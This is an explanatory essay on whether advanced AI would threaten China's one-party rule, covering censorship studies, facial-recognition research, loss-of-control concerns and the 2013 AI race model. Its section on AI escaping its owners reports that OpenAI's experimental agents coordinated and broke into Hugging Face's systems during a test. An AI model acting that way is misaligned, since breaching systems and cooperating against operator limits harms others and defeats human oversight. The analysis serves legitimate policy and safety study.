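# Would advanced AI threaten one-party rule? The argument and its place in US-China competition

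## What the argument claims and what a ruling party needs to keep control

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has ruled China since 1949 and permits no legal competitor. Politicians, researchers and AI companies disagree about how very capable artificial intelligence would affect that rule. Some expect it to end the Party's control, which would give Beijing a reason of its own to hold back from developing it. Others expect it to make authoritarian rule permanent and conclude that democracies must build it first.

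A CNBC report of 2 December 2024, which NBC Los Angeles republished as *China's AI balancing act*, briefly presented both sides of the dispute. The physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had called for a pause in advanced AI development. He said that China's government has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outsmart humans, because it wants to stay in control and AGI could end that control. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, would not count on such restraint. She said that people had made similar predictions about the internet and that all of them had proved false.

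They differ on whether AGI would endanger the Party and on whether the Party's leaders would hold back from building it if they thought it would. A government may build a system that it considers dangerous.

### What keeps a one-party state in power

Political control means a ruling party's ability to decide who holds organised power: the army, police, officials, firms and media. Chinese officials use "political security" to mean the safety of Party rule and the political system.

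One-party regimes made up 57 per cent of all authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2006, according to Magaloni and Kricheli's *Political Order and One-Party Rule* (2010). That figure includes states where opposition parties may stand for election but rarely take power. The studies they review find that one-party regimes outlive other dictatorships and suffer fewer coups. Magaloni and Kricheli caution that the conditions that lead rulers to build a party may also be what keeps them in office. They also found that one-party regimes are less likely than military ones to become democracies when they collapse, so the end of Party rule would not necessarily make China democratic.

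Research on such regimes points to four supports: information, loyal enforcers, economic performance and the absence of any rival organisation.

Information is the least obvious of these needs. People who fear the police hide what they think, so a ruler cannot tell how much discontent there is. The ruler then represses too much, concedes too little, and is surprised by a revolt. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Martin Dimitrov, interviewed in *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’* (Marquis 2023), thinks communist regimes have partly solved it. They collect information through the secret police, Party members, and classified journalism that circulates only among officials. They also learn from petitions, because citizens who complain about unpaid wages have no reason to lie. Surveillance is less reliable in his view, since people who know they are being watched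 may put on an act, so a state that watches more people does not necessarily learn more about what they want. In most Chinese provinces, more than half of petitions now arrive electronically, but the number of petitions keeps falling, which Dimitrov attributes to officials seldom responding. Good information is also not enough to keep a regime in power. Communist Bulgaria built much the same system as China, and its regime still fell after the protests of 1989.

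The ruler needs the same kind of knowledge about his own side. Magaloni and Kricheli note that even loyal elites sometimes misreport how much control the ruler has, and that a ruler who relies heavily on terror comes to depend on the people who carry it out. The standard example is Romania in December 1989. Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* how a government-organized rally of about 100,000 people turned against Nicolae Ceauşescu. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest.

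Popular uprisings topple authoritarian leaders less often than their fame suggests. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit was clear. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Svolik counted leaders rather than parties, and a party can outlive the leader it removes, as the Soviet party did when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Still, the count suggests that a Chinese leader has more to fear from colleagues, generals and police chiefs than from crowds. The Party manages that danger partly by deciding who gets promoted, since officials stay loyal because they expect promotion.

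Economic performance wins the consent of everyone else. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies depend on results more than outsiders assume. East Germany failed to deliver what its ideology had promised and collapsed, while the Chinese Party won back public support after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 with growth, nationalism and ideology. Gerschewski says these cases illustrate the point but do not prove it. Growth can also conflict with control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese AI policy, in which minimal regulation and heavy investment from 2017 to early 2020 gave way to a crackdown on technology companies that lasted until late 2022.

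Communist parties allowed no rival organisations. They placed members among workers, teachers and youth groups, sometimes inside families, and they controlled access to jobs and housing. A citizen with a grievance therefore had nowhere to take it except to the party, and no easy way to find out how many others shared it.

### The AI terms

Today's chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and software adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. Further training steers it towards the kind of answer its developers want. No one writes out a list of permitted sentences at any stage, so a censor cannot check a model the way he checks a newspaper. An AI agent is usually a language model with tools that let it run programs,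 send messages and work through a task in many steps.

AGI has no agreed definition, but a common one is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Journalists often blur the two, and *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) treats them as the same. The difference matters to a ruling party, which might manage a system as able as a good official much as it manages officials. It is unclear whether anyone could manage a superintelligence. The Trump administration adds to the confusion by using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) distinguishes that usage from what Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, meant in a November 2026 warning. Wang was referring to self-improving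 AI that far surpasses the best human minds, and he feared that people could lose control of it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Tegmark, writing for his Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, says that leading experts agree there is no reliable way to do this for AGI. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of those who run it and they cannot stop or correct it. A badly aligned system that its operators can switch off does not meet this definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which regaining control could be very costly or impossible. Researchers now study loss of control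 as a subject of its own, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a separate heading for assessing it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI threatens the Party may mean that it spreads forbidden ideas, that it escapes its owners' control, or that it shifts power to some group other than the leadership. Proving one of these claims does little to support the others.

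One incident illustrates the claim about ideas. According to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, a Chinese web platform withdrew a chatbot after a user asked it what the Chinese dream was and it answered, "To live in America." How serious this is depends on what Chinese chatbots say after censorship and whether their answers change what people do. An embarrassing reply does not threaten a government, but such replies would start to matter if they helped discontented people find each other and organise.

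Chinese regulation concentrates on this danger. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts a Californian law, which requires companies to plan for an AI system that exceeds human control, with Chinese rules, which focus more on information control and data protection. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, finds the same priorities in an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026. Chen put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations, and did not mention human extinction. But President Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" of AI three months earlier, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, so Chen's essay does not show that Beijing ignores that risk.

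Evidence on whether AI could escape its owners has to come from how AI systems behave, in any country, not from Chinese public opinion. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during what was meant to be a controlled test, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Burg and Jekielek report that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that at least 700 of the agents joined the attack. The conditions were unusual, because OpenAI had set the agents an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual protections. The episode is good evidence that agents can cooperate against limits their operator has set, but weak evidence that an AI system could displace a government, which has an army and can cut off the system's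 electricity.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) applies this claim to authoritarian states, arguing that they rest on threats and loyalty and that neither works on an AI agent. The police cannot frighten it into a confession, and it can only simulate devotion to the Party. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out why rulers need loyalty. Ceauşescu needed it because soldiers can refuse orders. A machine that reliably carries out orders does not need to be loyal, and a security force of such machines would have kept firing in Bucharest. The effect on this support therefore depends on alignment. If engineers solve it, AI removes the risk that a ruler's forces will refuse orders, but if they fail, he has armed something he cannot punish. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses the first possibility, describing how AI systems expand a state's capacity for coercion and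 let it act against people before they have done anything. It relies on public information about systems that governments often keep secret, so its account has gaps.

The claim that power could move elsewhere does not depend on the AI or the public rebelling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Burg and Jekielek that whoever controls an "army of superintelligences" would in effect control the country. In China that could be a company. The Party has faced a milder version of this problem before. When Jack Ma's financial firm Ant Group grew too powerful, regulators stopped its stock market listing and forced a restructuring, as The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recounts. The case shows that the Party could still break a very rich firm, but not what would happen with a firm whose product the army and the ministries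 had come to depend on. The relevant evidence is who holds the chips and the models, who can switch them off, and who appoints those people.

Svolik's figures give this claim more weight than it usually gets, because the group that gains could be the security service, a faction of the leadership or the top leader himself, as well as a company. Svolik explains that a dictator's allies can restrain him only if they are able to remove him, and that a leader they can no longer remove, such as Mao Zedong in his later years, does not have to share power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has a related worry about autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he fears too few "fingers on the button". AI that frees one man from needing generals and officials would strengthen him and weaken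 the Party as an organisation, so it could threaten the Party without threatening Xi.

On this view, Tegmark and Schaefer were partly discussing different things. Tegmark warns about AI that escapes its owners' control. The failed predictions about the internet were mainly about the spread of ideas and the organising it would make possible, and the internet could not act on its own.

### Race and shared risk

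The race framing presents AI as a contest between states, won by the first to reach a certain level of capability. President Trump said in July 2026, in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, that "whoever wins with AI is going to win." Anthropic wrote the same year that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. The shared-risk framing presents AI as a danger to all states, which they share an interest in limiting. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought together two researchers based in North America and two in China, and all four agreed that prominent warnings of human extinction were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Xi used the same framing that summer when he said that countries must work together to keep AI under human control.

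A speaker's fears about AI do not predict which framing he will use. Senator Ted Cruz accepted that killer robots were possible and said he would rather they were American than Chinese, CBS News reports. Amodei has called for slower development, but also for keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they can slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance.

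Much depends on whether a country would benefit from getting AGI first. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, whom CBS News quotes, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of what the other will do. That description assumes the winner benefits, which Tegmark denies. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) quotes him as saying that whoever gets AGI first, including Washington, will lose control to it. If he is right, China has reason to stop whatever the United States does, whereas Capri's account implies that neither government can risk slowing down without some assurance about the other.

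## The internet, surveillance and one-party rule before 2023

Kendra Schaefer bases her doubts about AGI on a comparison with the internet, which many people in Washington around 2000 expected to loosen one-party rule in China. President Bill Clinton gave a well-known version of this view on 8 March 2000, while asking Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations before it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) predicted that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem" and compared China's existing efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

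Part of Clinton's argument was that WTO membership would make phones and computers cheaper in China, where the number of internet addresses had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year. Chinese citizens had once lived in government housing, worked in government factories and read government newspapers, and he thought the Party would have fewer means of controlling them as they left state firms. He conceded that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform and would only force China to face the choice about reform sooner. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand", which suggests that a country was unlikely to innovate and stay authoritarian.

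Clinton believed that China's leaders knew opening the economy could bring unrest and demands for freedom, but went ahead because a closed economy might destabilise the country even more. If he was right, the Party has already accepted a technology that it considered a political risk. This counts against Tegmark's view that Beijing has little incentive to build AGI, but not conclusively. The Party could add controls to the internet as problems appeared, and people who fear AGI doubt that anyone would get the chance to do the same with it.

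### How the censorship works

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) describes three layers of control. The Great Firewall blocks entire foreign websites, including Facebook and Twitter. Chinese companies offer close substitutes, so the firewall does more to cut users off from foreigners than to limit what they can say to each other. Keyword filters stop people from posting banned words, but users get round them with characters that sound or look similar. The Chinese for "river crab", for instance, sounds like the word for "harmonious", which appears in the official slogan "harmonious society". Once a post is online, human censors read it and delete it if they find it objectionable. Wordplay is little help at that stage because the censors understand it too.

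The Chinese government leaves much of the censorship to internet companies. It can fine them or shut them down if they break its guidelines, so they employ their own censors, up to 1,000 at a single site. The state also has some 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors of its own. It enlists an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members" to post comments in its favour.

To see how companies manage this, the same three researchers set up their own Chinese social media site, which they never opened to the public. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, report that the software came with no filtering switched on but offered many ways to filter, including by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The software company's support staff readily explained how to satisfy the government, and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000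 users. People in the industry were often unsure what the rules required. The researchers think this vagueness partly serves the government, since people are more cautious when they are unsure of the limits.

### What the censors delete

Most earlier research assumed that the censors wanted to suppress criticism of the Party. King and his co-authors tested this against the possibility that the censors wanted to stop people from organising, whatever those people thought of the government. In the first half of 2011 their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. The researchers collected 3,674,698 posts on 85 topics and analysed a random 127,283 of them. On average the censors deleted about 13 per cent of posts, mostly within 24 hours.

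The political sensitivity of a topic explained little of this. Censors deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16 per cent on those they had rated least sensitive, such as a popular video game. The event people were discussing mattered much more. The researchers identified 87 bursts of online conversation and traced each to an event. They compared the share of posts deleted during a burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. When the event involved a protest, a person who had organised protests before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. When the event was a government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower.

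In discussions of three such events, including the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts, whether the posts attacked the state or defended it. They removed about 10 per cent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, again regardless of the writer's opinion. One surviving post accused the Party of breaking its promise of democracy and mentioned the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Yet censors deleted posts about a false, non-political rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had caused panic buying in Zhejiang province. Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions to this pattern, because censors deleted a great deal of both all the time.

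The 2011 data missed posts that never appeared, because many sites automatically hold some posts for review before publishing them. To include these posts, the researchers ran an experiment in 2013, in which they opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts, all written by hand. They randomly assigned each account either to praise the government over a protest and criticise it over a policy, or to do the reverse. Writing about a protest or a similar event raised the probability of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post praised or criticised the government made no consistent difference across twelve events.

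The automatic filters were widespread but crude. Two thirds of the sites used them, they caught 40 per cent of all posts submitted, and 63 per cent of the posts they caught never appeared. But they were only slightly better than chance at identifying posts about protests, and if anything they held back more posts supporting the government than criticising it, because both kinds used the same words. Human censors corrected the mistakes.

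Neither study measured arrests, threats or self-censorship, so the police could still have visited a person whose angry post stayed online. King and colleagues expect that the discussions they could not observe mattered most to the government. The data come from 2011 and 2013, around the time Xi Jinping took power, and cannot show how much criticism his government tolerated later. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts these findings with work by Tai (2014), who argued that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both may be right if the Party holds news organisations to a stricter standard than ordinary users.

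Even so, the studies help explain why Clinton's prediction failed. He assumed that people who could communicate freely would be able to demand a greater say. The Party let hundreds of millions of people go online and complain, but concentrated on preventing them from acting together.

### The ruler's information problem

Leaving complaints online may also help the Party with the dictator's dilemma, the problem that a ruler who represses people knows less about what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, who named the problem, concluded that dictators cannot rely on fear alone and must also buy loyalty, for example with well-paid jobs.

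Public criticism gives a ruler some of the information he loses through repression. As King and colleagues point out, leaders in Beijing can learn from a wave of angry posts that a local official is corrupt or incompetent, and replace him before the anger turns into a protest. That is a plausible reason for the pattern of deletions, but the studies did not test whether officials use the posts this way.

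Clinton's speech contains an example of the same logic, although he drew a different lesson from it. Shenyang had failed to pay its residents a promised bonus, and a large protest followed. The local government then let residents vote in limited elections for candidates the Party had chosen. A Party official quoted in the speech said the city had to give people a say "in order to improve social control", but Clinton took the elections as a first step towards democracy.

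By the late 2010s AI seemed to offer rulers another way to cope with not knowing what their citizens think. If cameras and software can identify troublemakers early, the state may not need to know everyone else's views. Sceptics reply that the software learns from records that are already distorted because people hide their views out of fear.

### Facial recognition and protest

The most detailed evidence that AI strengthens the Party comes from *AI-tocracy*, a paper by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and how the purchases affect the companies that sell it.

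The researchers combined several sets of records. A database built from news reports supplied 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The researchers also identified 28,023 contracts in which police and other security bodies hired facial-recognition companies, out of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One of the police contracts, with a city department in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. Software registrations showed what 7,837 facial-recognition companies were producing.

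Police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

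Some other local change might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore isolated the part of unrest they could predict from local weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on what software the police buy. Weather mattered mainly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, so they used the two in combination. The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, and it persisted when they controlled for local income and government revenue. Police also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after acquiring facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

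It was harder to measure whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. The economists asked instead whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for place and time, their model is:

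unrest = a × weather + b × technology + c × (weather × technology)

c measures how much the technology weakens the effect of the weather. In the basic estimate, a was about 0.92 and c about −0.23, so one extra standard deviation of facial recognition removed about a quarter of the unrest that favourable weather would otherwise have produced. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was half or more, although cameras alone did not reduce the weather's effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run local governments bought more AI and also had fewer protests.

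With all the economists' adjustments included, the margin of error around the estimate of a quarter runs from almost no reduction to slightly more than half. Censorship may also have distorted the unrest data. Beraja and colleagues say that the authorities do not generally censor reports of local unrest, but the studies of social media found that censors most wanted to remove posts about protests. If the places with the most surveillance were also the best at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. Censorship probably does not explain the whole effect, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

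The companies also benefited. After a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such a place came from another part of government, although few exported. Rival facial-recognition companies did not appear to lose out, but the economists could not tell whether the boom drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

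Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, because police demand leads companies to improve the technology, which then helps the police. That is close to the opposite of Clinton's claim about innovation and political empowerment. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their evidence concerns crowds, while Svolik's count suggests that authoritarian leaders have more to fear from insiders than from crowds. Facial recognition might help a leader watch his generals, but the study has no data on that.

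### Can AI tell a ruler what people think?

Political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace took the sceptical side in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. AI systems learn from data that people and institutions produce, and in an autocracy fear and flattery distort that data. A ruler who consults such a system may get his own assumptions back in a form that looks objective. If he acts on them and his officials report success, the next round of data is worse. AI may deepen political divisions in democracies, but elections and a free press can still show a government that it is wrong. The essay concludes that AI could make dictators more dangerous by making them more confident in their mistakes. It explains how such systems might go wrong but does not measure how often they do.

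The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea with Chinese censorship data. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people who expect punishment hold back what they think, which leaves an AI system less useful information to learn from. Yang found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurately AI decided what to censor. The loss was greatest during crises, when people started to say what they had been hiding and a government would most want the system to work. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. Adding material from countries with free speech did help, so the Party's censorship software may benefit from speech that the Party does not censor.

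Yang and Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers who conducted the censorship studies, had earlier compared software trained on Chinese Wikipedia with software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia. The two versions learned different associations for words such as "democracy". In this case censorship had an effect the Party would welcome, and the same thing can happen in chatbot training.

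Yang's results are compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues, because they studied systems that do different jobs. Facial recognition can identify even people who hide their opinions, because they cannot easily hide their faces. Software that censors posts or tracks public opinion needs examples of what people say when they are not afraid. The Party could therefore become better at breaking up protests while learning less about why people protest. The facial-recognition data cover only seven years, and such a weakness might take longer to show.

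### Systems that act by themselves

In all the systems these studies examined, people made the important decisions. Censors chose which posts to delete, and police decided what to do when a camera recognised someone. The filters made many mistakes, but they had no goals of their own, and none of the studies could have detected a system working against its operators. Anyone who expects AI to undermine the Party by spreading forbidden ideas still has to explain why the methods that worked on websites would fail on AI.

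Some of those methods would work poorly on AI agents. Censors could take up to a day to delete a post because it stayed where it was until they found it. An agent that breaks into another computer may do its damage within minutes, and switching the agent off later does not undo that damage. Making companies responsible for their agents looks more promising, since the Party can punish managers. But restraining an agent is harder than deleting a post, and a company can obey an order to do it only if it knows how. OpenAI's limits did not keep its agents out of Hugging Face.

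## How AI came to be described as a race, 2013 to 2022

The research on censorship and facial recognition deals with one government and its own population. Rivalry with another country creates the prisoner's dilemma that Alex Capri described, in which each country speeds up for fear of the other. Researchers had analyzed this reasoning several years before politicians applied it to the United States and China.

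### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the reasoning into a short mathematical model. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. The model has teams rather than countries. The teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can speed up by taking fewer precautions. Five quantities describe the race:

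- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

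A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

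In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors considered two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's. They thought this was close to the real situation at the time, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The two teams are in identical positions, so they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time.

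If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s to the team, and a win for its rival is worth s(1 − e), so it gains s × e each time it wins instead of the rival. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. Neither team has a reason to move when the gain equals the cost:

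ε × s × e = ε/2, so s = 1/(2e)

With full enmity, s and the probability of disaster are both 1/2. The paper's general formula, s = µ/(en), gives the same value of s.

If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team wins, but it must not be so careful that the other team would want to overtake it. To overtake, the weaker team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team stops competing when these are equal, at s = Δ/e.

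With full enmity, the leader's safety level therefore equals its lead. If the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the leader's average safety level is 1/3 and the overall probability of disaster rises to 2/3. The paper's formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same result.

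The paper includes a case where each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each then chooses s = c/(1 + e), so with full enmity even the most capable team possible goes no higher than 1/2. The probability of disaster is again 2/3. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in all three cases:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster, e = 1 | Probability of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
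| Neither team's capability | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| Both teams' capabilities | 2/3 | 5/12 |

At both levels of enmity, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength, a result that Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing compromises between speed and safety. But at the lower level of enmity, two teams that know everything about each other are safer than two that know only about themselves, so secrecy is not always safer.

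In the model, adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the probability is 4/5. The risk falls when skill carries more weight. If capability ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two hostile teams without information choose complete safety.

### What the model takes for granted

The fractions depend on convenient assumptions, such as all capabilities being equally likely, so they are not forecasts. The conclusion that competition causes danger depends mainly on two other assumptions, that every precaution slows a team down and that only the first team to finish gets anything. If customers or generals refuse to use an unreliable system, safety work may help a team win, which weakens the incentive to skimp on it. If the race has no finish line, a team that falls behind can catch up later and has less reason to take risks.

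The model is also optimistic in some ways. It lets a team choose complete safety, which Tegmark thinks is not yet possible with AGI. It also assumes that every team knows the true odds. A team that underestimated the danger would take more risks than the equations predict.

The teams in the model also cannot negotiate or submit to a regulator. Armstrong and his co-authors suggested building trust between nations, merging projects and agreeing to take more precautions than the equilibrium would produce. Later models changed the details. According to Hatz's 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, closely matched rivals were also particularly dangerous in a 2022 model.

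### China's plan for 2030

In 2017, descriptions of an AI race shifted from teams to countries. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's goal for 2020 was to keep pace with the most advanced countries. By 2025 China was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies. By 2030 its theories, technologies and applications should reach "world-leading levels", making China "the world's primary AI innovation center".

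A summary in China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) translates the 2030 goal more cautiously, as Chinese AI that will "generally be world-leading". Both wordings are ambitious, and "primary" implies a place ahead of everyone else. But the 2030 goal does not mention AGI or any level of capability at which one country would have won. Its numerical targets are for industry size, with China's core AI industry growing from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030, and related industries from 1 trillion to 10 trillion.

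Still, the drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". They also listed what China lacked, including major original research, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The drafters also expected AI to help with political control. They thought it would let officials detect changes in what people thought and felt, and would be irreplaceable in maintaining social stability. Yang's later work on censorship software gives reason to doubt that AI can detect all such changes. The drafters warned, too, that AI could affect the management of government and social stability, and asked for it to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". They saw some political danger in AI but chose to develop it quickly, much as Clinton thought China's leaders had seen danger in opening the economy and opened it anyway.

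Four specialists who worked on the translation disagreed about how to read the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre said it was "not a moonshot", because the Moon programme had one clear goal and the Chinese plan was a long list of wishes. He thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a bid for world domination, since its main concerns were domestic, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Elsa Kania put more weight on rivalry. She pointed to the plan's provisions for sharing advances between civilian companies and the army, and thought China might overtake the United States.

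Paul Triolo and Graham Webster looked at who in China would benefit from the plan. It would keep science officials relevant, although private companies had most of the data and talent. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, add that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. Triolo and Webster also thought that AI in government might create a new source of power inside the state, like the security apparatus under its former chief Zhou Yongkang, who was by then in prison. This was an early version of the worry that AI could shift power away from the leadership even if no machine escaped control.

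### The American reaction

Many Americans paid more attention to the 2030 goal than to the domestic aims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

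Vladimir Putin supplied the best-known slogan the same year, saying that the country that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Defense One (2018) pointed out that the United States had not yet produced a strategy of its own to match the Chinese plan. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that by April 2019 the White House had launched the American AI Initiative and the Pentagon had an AI strategy. Later that year Defense Secretary Mark Esper urged technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions.

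The story was also useful to companies facing regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Transformer says he warned of falling behind Chinese competitors if Congress restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

Transformer's article tells this history from a critic's point of view. Its writer based much of it on a paper she co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had opposed race rhetoric since 2017.

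### Can the word do harm by itself?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made his original argument with his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which separates the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. An actual race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, as in the 2013 model, and make conflict more likely. Describing AI as a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because people act on the description.

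Suppose Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is rushing to build a powerful AI system, so it spends more and relaxes its rules. Beijing concludes that the Americans are trying to dominate it and starts to rush as well. Neither government would then find any reason to doubt the original belief, even though it was false. CNAS gave a similar warning in 2019, arguing that describing AI as an arms race misrepresented its risks and created new ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still think that the United States could provoke a race with China in this way.

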